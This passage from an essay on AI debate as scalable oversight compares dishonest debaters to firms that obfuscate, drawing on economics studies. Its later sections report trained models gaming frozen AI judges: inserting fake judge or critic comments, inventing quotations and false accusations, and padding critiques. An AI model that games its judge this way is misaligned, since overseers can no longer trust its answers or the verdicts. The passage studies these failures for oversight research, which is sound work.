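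The judges also did as well after seeing only the critic's opening verdict as after a full exchange. Advisers may not need to be opponents. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), they worked together to reduce a dispute to simpler points that a weak judge could verify. This improved judges' accuracy by 12.9 percent on average, and by up to 27.5 percent in some conditions.

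Elasky and colleagues state that the problem of obfuscated arguments doesn't directly apply to their protocol. Their results are good evidence that an independent critic can help with ordinary mistakes, but they don't test what happens when the critic can't find the flaw.

### An opponent or a single adviser for human judges

People seem to benefit more consistently from hearing both sides. Carro and colleagues used claims about subjects such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion, where a layperson might easily believe something false. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, either read a debate or questioned a single adviser, and then chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the adviser, and the adviser defended the false statement in half of the prepared cases.

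The rise in accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent came from an experiment with 92 people. About 21 percent of them switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and 4 percent switched the other way. Among the 80 people who questioned a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The adviser led a similar share of people from the wrong answer to the right one, but led even more from right to wrong.

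The single adviser also raised people's average confidence more than the debate did, from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with 58 to 68 in the debate group. Obfuscation would have the same effect of making people surer without making them more accurate, but Carro and colleagues didn't measure whether the adviser hid or complicated anything.

The evidence that debate beats a single adviser is weaker than the evidence that debate improved on people's earlier answers. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. Its final accuracy was nine points higher, but with groups this small, a gap of that size could easily be chance. Each side was also limited to three turns of 100 words, which left a dishonest debater little space for a 200-step argument, and nobody had trained the debaters to win.

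Results for AI judges varied by model. When Carro and colleagues didn't assign the judges a belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that was not statistically significant, and it did no better with a single adviser. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The larger models had probably already learned many of the facts in training, so debate could add little. They also think the gap in ability between judge and debaters may matter, with Claude Sonnet 4 too close to the debaters and the small models too weak to assess their arguments. This explanation is tentative because they didn't deliberately vary the gap.

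### Advisers who compete for influence

AI companies that sell competing assistants are more like rival firms than debaters are. Their models may act to influence what a user does rather than to win an argument. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows that a user can sometimes do as well with several misaligned advisers as with one that fully shares the user's goals.

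The main example is a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Suppose there are two drugs and two advisers. Each adviser values the patient's health, but adds a bonus of 0.2 if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug and a penalty of 0.2 if the doctor prescribes the other. Neither adviser shares the doctor's goal, but the average of their goals matches it because the bonuses and penalties cancel.

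Suppose the advisers' strategies leave patients 0.1 worse off than if the doctor had all the relevant information. If either adviser switched to telling the doctor everything, patients would gain 0.1, and the advisers' combined score would rise by 0.2. At least one adviser would be better off switching, so the original strategies weren't an equilibrium. The argument works because the doctor would make the same decision whichever adviser revealed the truth.

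More generally, suppose some weighted average of the advisers' goals, plus a constant, is always within ε of the user's goal. Then in every equilibrium, the user does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned adviser. If both advisers favoured the same drug by 0.2, ε would be 0.1, and the doctor could lose up to 0.2. The guarantee therefore depends on the advisers having different biases. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the approach from one user to many, and finds that competition can force providers to reveal everything even when they speak to each user privately.

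The model also depends on a very capable user. The doctor knows each adviser's rule for deciding what to say, shares the advisers' starting beliefs about how likely each possibility is, and uses Bayes' rule to draw the correct conclusion from every conversation. An adviser can withhold information, but it can't gain by making an argument long, because the doctor understands every argument without effort.

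Collina and colleagues also study a user with "bounded rationality", who usually chooses the best action but sometimes picks a slightly worse one. This user's beliefs are still correct given the information received. Spiegler's bank customers make a different kind of mistake, because they judge a whole bank by one fee. Collina and colleagues also assume that every adviser has the same information and that an honest one could pass on enough of it, so their model doesn't cover a flaw that no adviser can find.

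In a third version, the user tries each adviser on many cases and then relies only on the best one. This needs fewer assumptions about how information is distributed, and it resembles how people choose a supplier. But the user has to know how well each adviser's recommendations would turn out on average. A doctor may eventually learn that from patients' recoveries, but an engineer who can't tell whether step 137 is true may be unable to judge the advice until the bridge is built.

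## Whether complexity gives the dishonest side away

A judge who can't tell whether step 137 of an argument is true can still see that the argument has 200 steps. If only dishonest debaters made complicated arguments, the judge could hold complexity against them without understanding the argument. But this would be a mistake if honest debaters also have reasons to make complicated arguments.

### Why complexity should be a bad sign

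The full-disclosure argument applies to complexity as well as silence. Suppose the sellers of the $90, $60 and $30 products must each state their product's quality, either in one line or in forty pages that few people can follow. The sellers of the $90 and $60 products would choose one line, for the same reason that they would rather prove their quality than stay silent. Buyers could then assume that any forty-page statement came from the seller of the $30 product, and wouldn't need to read it.

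In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) tested this reasoning in a laboratory with 294 participants, most of them students. In each of 30 rounds, the sender in each pair saw a secret number from 1 to 10 and chose how many numbers to put in a report, up to 20. A computer then filled the report with numbers that added up to the secret one. The receiver had 60 seconds to guess the secret number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high.

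A sender whose number was 3 could therefore show a single 3, or twenty positive and negative numbers that added up to 3. Senders could not lie, and the only use of a long report was to hide the answer. By the full-disclosure argument, every sender with a number above 1 should have reported it plainly.

Senders used five or fewer numbers in their reports only 43 percent of the time. Those whose secret number was 1 or 2 used fifteen or more numbers 72 percent of the time, compared with about 11 percent for those whose secret number was 9 or 10. Complexity was therefore strong evidence of bad news. About 78 percent of the reports with fifteen or more numbers came from senders whose secret number was 5 or less.

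Receivers did not make enough use of this evidence. When reports had twenty numbers, the secret number averaged 3.5 and the guesses averaged 4.1. Some of this gap came from people who ran out of time and had a random guess entered for them, but the others still guessed about half a point too high. Receivers learned the right answer after each of the 30 rounds and improved over time, but not by enough to make hiding low numbers unprofitable.

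Most participants knew that long reports were suspicious. When Jin and colleagues asked afterwards what the average secret number had been for reports with 16 to 20 numbers, participants said 2.5. The true average was 3.6, so they were too suspicious of these reports in general. Yet their guesses about individual reports of this length had averaged 4.2. Only 13 percent overestimated the average when asked afterwards.

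Overconfidence may explain the difference. Of the 160 participants who also took an arithmetic test, 34 percent overestimated how many questions they had answered correctly. Someone who hurriedly adds twenty numbers and gets 7 should suspect a mistake, because only about 5 percent of the long reports had a secret number of 7. A person who trusts their arithmetic will guess 7 anyway. Adding overconfidence to a statistical model of the receivers improved its predictions much more than adding naivety did.

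A judge in an AI debate could make the same mistake by distrusting long arguments in general but trusting their own reading of the one they are judging. This is a reason to put a length penalty in the rules instead of leaving it to the judge's discretion.

Vagueness, like arithmetic, can hide bad news in a true report. In a related experiment, *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) found that senders profited from vague messages, which fooled receivers who didn't think about why a sender would be vague.

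Complexity also went with worse deals in a large European market. In *Catering to investors through product complexity*, Célérier and Vallée (2016) studied 53,541 structured products that banks sold to households between 2002 and 2010. These are investments whose return follows a formula based on something such as a stock index. One product, Fixeo, ended after 18 months with a 12 percent gain if the index had not fallen. Otherwise it ran for three years and paid a 24 percent gain if the index had recovered by then. If it had not, investors got their money back, unless the index had fallen by more than 40 percent, in which case they bore the whole loss.

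They measured complexity in three ways: the number of features in the formula, the number of scenarios it distinguished, and the length of its description. Fixeo had three features, four scenarios and a 636-character description. A simpler product, which returned the investor's money plus half of any rise in the index, had one feature, one scenario and a 226-character description. A data company wrote all the descriptions in the same style, so a bank couldn't affect the measures by padding its brochures.

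Banks advertised these products by their headline rate, the annual return in the best case, which was 8 percent for Fixeo. Among products with such a rate, the headline rate was 0.29 percentage points higher for each extra feature, after adjusting for differences such as the bank, country and year. The bank's hidden markup, which averaged 0.76 percent, was also 0.34 points a year higher for each extra feature. Among products that had matured, the return was about 0.4 points a year lower for each extra feature.

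The markup figures are less certain than the others because Célérier and Vallée could price only 141 products, all tied to the same index. They also consider a more innocent explanation, that complicated products share risk and suit investors' needs better. This could explain the link between complexity and headline rates, but they argue that it doesn't explain why complicated products were more profitable for banks. In *What Drives Financial Complexity* (2013), they call complexity a "by-product" of selling to people who want high returns. On that view, the complicated formula is there mainly to make an attractive headline rate possible, and the confusion is a side effect.

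### Why good arguments can be complicated too

The laboratory experiment left out any honest reason for a long report. A company may need technical detail to explain why a new technology is promising, but it can also use such detail to hide a technology's failure. Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, model a manager who can do either.

The manager can issue a simple, detailed or obfuscated report. All investors can understand a simple report, but it leaves out so much that they may learn nothing from it. Experts learn everything from a detailed report, while other investors learn nothing. An obfuscated report looks just as complicated to other investors as a detailed one, but even experts may learn nothing from it except that the manager is obfuscating. The manager wants to maximize the share price, which is the average of what investors think the company is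 worth.

Suppose half the investors are experts, and that simple and obfuscated reports each have a 30 percent chance of getting the news across to those who can read them. On average, 50 percent of investors then learn the news from a detailed report, 30 percent from a simple one and 15 percent from an obfuscated one. If investors who learn nothing value a share at $50, and we ignore for now what they infer from the type of report, the expected prices are:

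| True value of a share | Detailed report | Simple report | Obfuscated report |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | $70 | $62 | $56 |
| $40 | $45 | $47 | $48.50 |
| $10 | $30 | $38 | $44 |

A manager with very good news writes the detailed report so that as many investors as possible learn it, while one with very bad news obfuscates. The manager with the $40 share would also gain slightly by obfuscating, but experts would notice and assume that the news was much worse, so the simple report is safer. Aghamolla and Smith prove that every equilibrium has this pattern if detailed reports inform more investors than simple ones do. There is always an equilibrium in which managers choose simple reports only for moderately bad news, so investors react badly to simple reports and well to complex ones.

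The pattern changes when few investors are experts, or when a simple report loses little information. Good news then comes in simple reports and very bad news in obfuscated ones, so complexity is a bad sign.

Aghamolla and Smith found some support for the main prediction in 203,749 quarterly company reports from 1994 to 2019. Reports were most complicated when the share price rose or fell sharply around the announcement, and simplest in between. The pattern was stronger in companies with more institutional investors, who are more likely to be experts. But the differences were small, and Aghamolla and Smith call the analysis exploratory. Companies with extreme results may also have more complicated business to report, although the pattern remained when the analysis adjusted for how complicated analysts' questions were.

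They suggest that the model applies to other technical communication, such as researchers presenting to an audience that only partly understands their methods. They don't mention AI debate, but the condition applies there too. Suppose a lay judge can follow a technical argument about the bridge 20 percent of the time. If a simple version would get the truth across half the time, an honest Alice would use it, and a technical argument would be a reason for suspicion. If the simple version would succeed only 10 percent of the time, an honest Alice would choose the technical one. The judge should therefore ask whether a simpler argument was available, which a layperson may not know, but Bob may know and can tell the judge.

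A second reason an honest side might choose complexity is that audiences make mistakes. Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco (2023), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex*, study a designer who chooses both the quality of a product and how hard it is to evaluate. In one of their examples, a politician has a good tax reform and enough support to pass it, and might not want to risk voters reading the proposal and misunderstanding it.

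Suppose voters think a reform is 80 percent likely to be good, and support anything more likely to be good than not. If the proposal is plain, 90 percent of those who read it judge it correctly. If the reform is good, the other 10 percent get a bad impression, which lowers their confidence to 31 percent, so they vote against it. If the proposal is so complicated that readers are right only 60 percent of the time, a bad impression lowers their confidence only to 73 percent, and everyone votes for it. A politician with a bad reform would make it complicated too, so voters can't tell from a proposal's complexity whether the reform is good.

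If voters start out only 20 percent confident, they will reject a complicated proposal whatever impression it makes. If a bad reform is plain, 10 percent of readers will mistakenly think it good, and their confidence will rise to 69 percent. A politician with a bad reform therefore does better to make it plain. In both cases, the choice depends on how much voters trust the politician, not on whether the reform is good. The choice also depends on voters making some mistakes even when a proposal is plain. Asriyan and colleagues show that if plain language made people certain, designers would offer only good, simple products.

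In their full model, whether quality and complexity rise together depends on what causes the change. When the designer's interests move closer to the buyer's, products get better and buyers become more trusting, which makes complexity more attractive. When demand rises for some other reason, products get more complicated and worse. They suggest that such a rise in demand could explain the structured products, because households increasingly wanted safe investments and trusted their advisers. Contrary to most of the obfuscation models, more competition makes products better and simpler, because a buyer who isn't convinced can move on to another designer.

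Similarly, if Alice became more honest during training and judges came to trust her more, she would have more to lose from being misread, and her arguments might become harder to evaluate. A developer who took this as a sign of growing dishonesty would be wrong.

### Complexity chosen before the answer is known

A seller may choose a level of complexity before knowing whether the product is good. *Strategic Obfuscation* (Linhares and Monte, 2025) gives the example of an online shop whose T-shirts suit 30 percent of people. The shop can offer a free trial, which lets a new customer find out whether the shirt suits them, or show only a few pictures. Neither the shop nor the customer knows the answer beforehand, so the shop's choice doesn't reveal it.

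Their buyer is rationally inattentive, which means that she decides how much to learn by weighing the benefit of information against the cost of processing it. The cost is:

λ × (uncertainty before learning − expected uncertainty afterwards)

The model measures uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when good and bad are equally likely and zero when the buyer is sure. The firm chooses λ. If λ is zero, the buyer learns everything, and if it is high enough, she learns nothing.

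Suppose a good product leaves a buyer $200 better off and a bad one leaves her $100 worse off. Without further information, she buys if she thinks the chance that it is good exceeds 100/(200 + 100), or one third. If she starts out thinking the chance is 40 percent, she will buy without learning more, so the firm makes learning the product's quality too difficult to be worth the effort.

Suppose the buyer initially thinks the product has a 25 percent chance of being good. If the firm hides everything, she won't buy. If it reveals everything, she buys only when the product is good, which is 25 percent of the time. By Linhares and Monte's formulas, the firm can raise this to at most 28 percent by making the product moderately hard to evaluate. She then buys about 85 percent of the good products and 10 percent of the bad ones, because avoiding those last mistakes isn't worth the effort.

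The firm prefers transparency when the buyer's mistakes are more expensive. If a bad product cost the buyer $200 instead of $100, she would want to be at least 50 percent sure before buying. Whether she started out 25 or 40 percent sure, she would then buy most often if the firm revealed everything. A policy that seems to hurt buyers, such as ending compensation for bad products, can therefore help them by giving firms a reason to be clear.

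This resembles a debater whose training has given it one style for all questions. If Alice writes 200 steps whether she is right or wrong, a judge can't tell from an argument's length whether it is honest, and marking down longer arguments only adds noise. Developers could instead make judges demand more certainty before accepting anything, by analogy with the more expensive mistakes in the model. A style that left judges unsure would then win less often. This works only if Alice can make the truth easy to find. The firm in the model can always do so by setting λ to zero, but Alice can't reveal a flaw she doesn't know about.

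### A judge who penalises length

Suppose a judge faces 1,000 long and short arguments in which Bob has found no flaw. Half are honest arguments for true conclusions, and half are dishonest arguments for false ones. Thirty percent of the honest arguments are long, compared with 80 percent of the dishonest ones. That makes 150 long honest arguments and 400 long dishonest ones, so by Bayes' rule:

P(honest | long) = 150/(150 + 400) ≈ 27 percent

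Of the 450 short arguments, 350 (78 percent) are honest. If the judge would otherwise accept all 1,000 arguments, rejecting the long ones avoids accepting 400 false conclusions but loses 150 true ones.

The judge could also apply a milder penalty by starting with a 27 percent chance that a long argument is honest, instead of 50 percent, and letting other evidence change the verdict. If an expert is three times as likely to approve an honest argument as a dishonest one, the expert's approval raises that chance from 27 to 53 percent. The judge would then accept some of the 150 true conclusions that a ban on long arguments would lose.

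The results of a ban change quickly with the assumptions:

| Situation | True conclusions lost | False conclusions stopped | Accepted arguments that are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 150 | 400 | 78% |
| Hard subject, where 80% of honest arguments are long too | 400 | 400 | 50% |
| 90% of all arguments are honest | 270 | 80 | 97% |
| Dishonest debaters learn to shorten half their long arguments | 150 | 200 | 54% |
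| Dishonest debaters learn to shorten all of them | 150 | 0 | 41% |

With the hard subject, the ban rejects 80 percent of both the honest and the obfuscated arguments, and those the judge accepts are no more reliable than before. This is the likely result where honest and obfuscated arguments look alike. When 90 percent of the arguments are honest, the accepted ones are more reliable, but a long argument still has a 77 percent chance of being honest.

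More generally, let π be the share of all arguments that are honest, *h* the share of honest arguments that are long, and *d* the share of dishonest ones that are long. If accepting a false conclusion is *L* times as bad as losing a true one, and the judge has no other evidence, rejecting long arguments is worthwhile when:

(1 − π) × *d* × *L* > π × *h*

In the original example, this holds if *L* is above 0.375. When 90 percent of the arguments are honest, *L* has to be above about 3.4. A value that high might be reasonable for a bridge, where accepting a false conclusion could kill people and losing a true one only delays construction. It would be harder to justify for a list of possible drugs to test, if testing a useless drug costs little and missing a good one does great harm.

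The last two rows of the table describe what could happen once debaters train against the penalty. Dishonest debaters learn to write short arguments, while the honest debaters with the 150 long arguments may have no shorter way to prove their conclusions. If every dishonest argument becomes short, the penalty removes only true conclusions, and a short argument is less likely to be honest than a randomly chosen argument was before.

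A penalty on length works better if honest debaters can shorten their arguments more easily than dishonest ones can. Some honest arguments are long only because of padding, and some AI judges favour padded answers, so a small penalty might only cancel that bias. A dishonest debater who relies on hiding one false step among 200 true ones has more trouble shortening the argument, because an engineer could check a 20-step version in an hour.

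But Alice might cut 200 steps to 20 by merging every ten into one. The engineer would then have fewer statements to check, but each would be harder to judge. A limit on sensitivity has an advantage here because it penalises an argument for depending on too many uncertain claims rather than for using too many words.

Developers could estimate *h* and *d* from debates about questions whose answers they already know. But those questions tend to have short, checkable arguments, so these debates would probably underestimate how often honest arguments need to be long. The penalty would then look safer in tests than it is on the hard questions for which people need debate, where it would reject more true conclusions.

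## Whether the audience learns faster than obfuscation grows

A length penalty stops helping once dishonest debaters learn to write short arguments. Audiences can learn too. Buyers find out which fees to look for, and developers can retrain a judge on the arguments that fooled it. How long obfuscation keeps working depends on which side learns faster and how hard it is to invent new forms of obfuscation.

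### Changing the product before buyers catch up

Carlin and Manso (2010), in *Obfuscation, Learning, and the Evolution of Investor Sophistication*, modelled the race between investor learning and obfuscation in the mutual fund market. In 2007, investors could choose from 8,029 funds, and many of the new ones differed little from the old.

Suppose a firm offers two money funds that differ only in their fees. Experts choose the cheaper one, and everyone else picks at random until they learn which one is cheaper. Once enough of them have learned, the firm adds a third fund with low fees and gradually raises the fees on the fund that used to be cheaper. The experts switch quickly, but the others have to start learning again. Carlin and Manso based this example on fee-setting that other economists had observed in the money fund industry.

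In the model, *x* is the share of investors who know which fund is best. It starts at *x*₀, the share of experts. If the others learn on their own, for instance by reading magazines, *x* grows at a speed set by λ:

d*x*/d*t* = λ(1 − *x*), which gives *x*(*t*) = 1 − (1 − *x*₀)e^(−λ*t*)

The firm earns *a* a year from each investor who knows the best fund and a larger amount, *b*, from each one who doesn't. At any time it can pay a cost *c* to change its funds, which sends *x* back to *x*₀. The firm then faces the same situation as at the start, so its best plan is to make changes at equal intervals. With an interest rate of *r*, it chooses the interval *t* that maximises:

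[∫₀ᵗ e^(−*rs*)(*a* *x*(*s*) + *b*(1 − *x*(*s*))) d*s* − *c* e^(−*rt*)] / (1 − e^(−*rt*))

The numerator is the profit from one interval, minus the cost of the change that ends it. The denominator accounts for repeating this forever. Roughly, the firm should change its funds when its current income has fallen to its average income over the interval, where the average is calculated after subtracting the cost of the change.

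If the values behind one of Carlin and Manso's graphs are read as dollars and years, the firm earns $10 a year from an investor who knows the best fund and $15 from one who doesn't. Half the investors are experts, and the others take a year on average to learn which fund is best. Changing its funds costs the firm $1 for each investor in the market, and the interest rate is 3 percent. The firm's annual income starts at $12.50 per investor and falls as people learn. After about 17 months, 88 percent of investors know the best fund, income is down to $10.62, and the firm changes its funds.

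### Why a little education can increase the waste

If investors never learned, the firm would have no reason to change anything, because its old funds would go on confusing people. If they learned instantly, a change would gain it nothing. The firm makes changes most often when investors learn at a moderate speed. In the example, the formula gives these results:

| Average time to learn | Time between changes | Yearly cost of changes, per investor | Firm's yearly income, per investor |
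|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 2.15 years | $0.46 | $11.93 |
| 2 years | 1.67 years | $0.60 | $11.70 |
| 1 year | 1.39 years | $0.72 | $11.35 |
| 6 months | 1.53 years | $0.65 | $10.78 |
| 4 months | never | $0 | falls to $10 |

An education programme that cut the learning time from four years to one would therefore raise spending on pointless changes by more than half. Carlin and Manso conclude that small programmes can reduce welfare and that only large ones are sure to help slow learners. In this example, the firm stops making these changes once people learn in less than about five months.

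This conclusion depends on what counts as a loss. In the basic model, the only loss is the cost of the changes, because fees just move money from investors to the firm. The investors in the table gain from every improvement in learning because they pay the firm less. Carlin and Manso also discuss losses to investors. Frequent changes lead some people to spend time and money becoming experts, and others to stay out of a market that might have suited them.

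It also matters how people learn. When they learn on their own, adding experts always makes the firm change its funds less often. When they learn from each other, the growth of *x* also depends on how many people already know:

d*x*/d*t* = λ*x*(1 − *x*)

If only 1 percent of investors are experts, few people have anyone to learn from, so the firm in the example waits more than two and a half years between changes. With 10 percent, it waits about a year and a half, and with 30 percent, about 1.3 years. Above 30 percent, adding more experts makes the firm wait longer.

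Competition reduces obfuscation in this model. Firms compete away all their profit on informed investors, while the uninformed choose a firm at random. A firm that changes its funds still pays the full cost of the change but gains from only its own share of the uninformed. If each uninformed investor is worth $5 a year and the other values stay the same, two firms would each change their funds about every three years. With three firms, none would, because a change would bring a firm at most 81 cents per investor in the market and cost $1.

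The result holds as long as part of the cost is fixed, whatever the firm's size. Carlin and Manso warn that it may not apply to every market, and that competition could increase obfuscation if it made learning harder, as in Carlin's 2009 model. They offer no data of their own. Their model predicts that funds with more widely varying prices should change more often, a prediction they believed nobody had tested.

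### A judge that never learns

In most experiments that train debaters, the judge stays the same throughout training. This corresponds to a learning speed of zero in Carlin and Manso's model. Once a debater finds a trick that works, it can keep using the trick for the rest of the run.

A model may quickly learn to get wrong answers past a judge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on grade-school maths problems without any opponent, rewarding them for solutions that a frozen judge accepted as correct. With a judge of 1.5 billion parameters, the smallest model needed about 19 training steps, or 1,200 solutions, to get halfway to having all its wrong answers accepted. By the end of training, the judge accepted 99 percent of them, up from 45 percent. With a judge of 7 billion parameters, the share rose only from 16 percent to 47 percent, and three of the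 four runs never reached the halfway point.

One wrong solution that the larger judge accepted was correct until the last line, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. No judge raised accuracy on new problems by more than four percentage points on average. For the smallest model, though, the judge was not the only obstacle, because training on the true answers didn't clearly help either.

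*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an opponent could protect a frozen judge from reward hacking. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge's verdicts supply the training reward. The Google DeepMind team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard competition maths problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67 percent of the problems. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. The researchers used the true answers only to measure progress.

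In the single-player baseline, Alice wrote a solution and the judge voted on it eight times. Her reward was the share of votes in her favour. In the debate version, Bob read her solution and wrote a critique before the vote, and his reward was the remaining share of the votes. The same model played both parts and learned from both.

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising, but her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to insert fake comments from the judge or Bob into her solutions. About 90 percent of her solutions contained them by 30 percent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 percent. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

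With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent for the baseline and 77.3 percent for a model trained on the true answers. Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between those two. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the two-point gain in peak accuracy. On questions without known answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

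The estimate of the peak is based on three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with the true answers. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87 percent, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The debate runs also used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. This slower training could explain part of the delay before any exploitation.

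### An opponent who learns in the judge's place

Bob, the critic, learned during these experiments, but the judge did not. When Kenton and colleagues used a frozen model as the critic in preliminary runs, debate did no better than the baseline. They conclude that Bob has to train alongside Alice. This may not hold in every setting, since they also cite work by Gould and colleagues in which optimising the critic added little.

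To see when each side was improving, they matched Alice and Bob against earlier and later versions of each other. Bob seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of training and Alice after about 40 percent. They saw no clear cycle in which one side found a new trick and the other learned to answer it. The mutual fund firm has to keep changing its products because its customers keep learning, but a frozen judge doesn't learn, so a debater's best methods don't go out of date unless the opponent finds an answer to them.

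A trick can also work on many questions. When the team trained on only a fifth of the problems, the baseline model learned to exploit the judge sooner. Its ability to win the judge's approval carried over to new problems better than its mathematical skill did. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, while mathematical skills are more specific. Debaters would then have less to learn to fool the judge than to solve the problems.

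### The critic who won by writing more

Bob could exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer texts. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the same experiments, that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. They think Bob has an advantage because he sees Alice's solution before he writes, while she has to prepare for any critique he might make.

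The team solved this by penalising Bob for writing more than a set number of words. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all kept training stable, though at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate. The limits applied only to what the judge could see, so Bob could reason privately at any length.

A word limit also stops Bob from explaining a subtle mistake in full. With 150 words, he could probably point to step 137 of the bridge argument, but he might not be able to teach a layperson the engineering needed to see why it is false. Kenton and colleagues recognise this drawback and think debaters will exploit the judge unless something restricts them.

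Bob pointed out real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but even with the limits he also quibbled over the wording of the problems. In some runs he was told to be an "Honest Broker" who confirmed correct solutions, and in others to make the strongest case he could against Alice. He ended up behaving the same way in both, because his reward was the same.

Bob behaved worse when the team weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. He invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and he often convinced the judge. When Alice was allowed to reply to the critique, she became almost as accurate as she had been with the stronger judge and no reply. Allowing a reply made no difference with the stronger judge, whose verdicts were already reliable.

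Kenton and colleagues state that exploitation gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it judges. Wang tested whether this gap in ability determines how quickly the judge is fooled, and found two cases where the judge was fooled sooner in the pairing that gave it the larger advantage. How deeply a model fooled the judge depended more on how well the judge could initially tell right answers from wrong ones. Nearly all of Wang's judges were at least as large as the models they judged, so the results provide little evidence about judges that are much weaker.

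### Higher accuracy alongside more exploitation

Kenton and colleagues compare their findings with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained debaters on maths problems with a weaker AI judge. In that study, Alice's accuracy rose too, but Bob increasingly won with baseless criticisms.

These results are compatible because the accuracy of Alice's solutions is different from the reliability of the judge. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90 percent of correct solutions and 30 percent of wrong ones. Bob then learns to make alarming accusations, and the figures fall to 40 and 10 percent. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but Alice is still four times as likely to win with a correct solution as with a wrong one, so training still favours accuracy. That incentive would disappear if Bob's accusations made the judge equally likely to accept correct and wrong solutions.

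Differences in the experiments may explain why Kenton and colleagues saw less exploitation than Wells and colleagues. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which their model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already solve and judge almost perfectly. Kenton and colleagues say this is probably why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, or a few hundred words. A critic that faces mostly correct solutions has few real mistakes to find, and can win more often by inventing some. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, and updated all of the models' parameters. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear which mattered.

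How much Bob's behaviour matters depends on what the developers want to use after training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton plan to use only Alice's first answer and to discard Bob. They compare him to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty, and they accept his false accusations as long as Alice learns to give correct answers. Those accusations would be a serious problem for anyone who wanted to use the judge's verdicts, or Bob's critiques, to decide whether a real bridge was safe.

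### How to score a debater who is still learning

In their November 2026 theory, Lechner and colleagues consider what debaters should aim for if they have to discover the judge's standards as they go. They show that the usual aim, minimising loss (the number of debates a player fails to win), can go badly wrong.

In one example, Alice faces the same yes-or-no question repeatedly and has two possible arguments, one sound and one weak. If she uses the sound one, the judge reaches the correct answer whatever Bob does. If she uses the weak one, the judge adopts whichever answer Bob supports. Alice doesn't know which answer is correct or which argument is sound, so she has four combinations of answer and argument to try. She picks one at random and keeps it until she loses.

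In the worst case for Bob, Alice uses the sound argument for the correct answer every time, and he loses every debate whatever he does. Every strategy is therefore equally good at minimising his worst-case loss, including always agreeing with Alice. But if he always agrees and she starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument, she will win every debate and never correct herself. She starts this way a quarter of the time, so 1,000 debates would produce at least 250 wrong answers on average.

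Lechner and colleagues propose that Bob should minimise regret instead, which counts only the losses he could have avoided. His best strategy is then to oppose Alice every time. This adds no regret when her argument is unbeatable, and he wins whenever it isn't. Alice drops each wrong combination after one defeat, and the expected number of wrong answers is at most 1.5, however long the debates continue. More generally:

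wrong answers ≤ Alice's regret + Bob's regret

Whenever Alice gives a wrong answer, one of the two debaters must have lost a debate they could have won with better play. If both keep their regret low, wrong answers will be rare.

A Bob trained by ordinary reinforcement learning probably wouldn't keep agreeing with Alice, because he would get more reward by objecting. Kenton and colleagues' Bob often conceded early in training but rarely later. The example is therefore a better guide to what a proof should measure than to what real debaters will do. It also assumes that the judge makes no mistakes. If the judge favours confident or lengthy criticism, a Bob who always objects may win debates he should lose.

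### What retraining the judge would change

Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong training against any fixed source of reward will find its flaws, however intelligent the source. Developers could avoid a fixed target by retraining the judge between rounds. The judge would then learn, like the investors in Carlin and Manso's model, and debaters would need new tricks.

A mutual fund firm pays for each change, so it waits until the extra income justifies the expense. A debater doesn't choose when to change, because training rewards whatever works against the current judge, and the developer pays for the computing. High costs can therefore discourage a firm from obfuscating but are less likely to discourage a debater. However, the developer can decide how quickly the judge learns, which no regulator can do for investors.

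If the analogy holds, retraining the judge only occasionally could produce a series of new tricks, each lasting until the next update. Carlin and Manso's firm stops obfuscating only when investors learn quickly, or when enough of them are experts from the start. In the example, it stops once experts make up about 79 percent of investors. A judge might learn enough to discourage obfuscation because developers can train it on every trick it has encountered, whereas most investors have to start learning again when the firm changes its funds.

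Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a small language model for four rounds against a reward model, which scores answers as a judge would. Before each round, they collected new ratings of the latest answers and retrained the reward model. It became harder to exploit, and it improved most when they kept the ratings from all earlier rounds. But the gains shrank after the third round, and some exploitation remained after the fourth.

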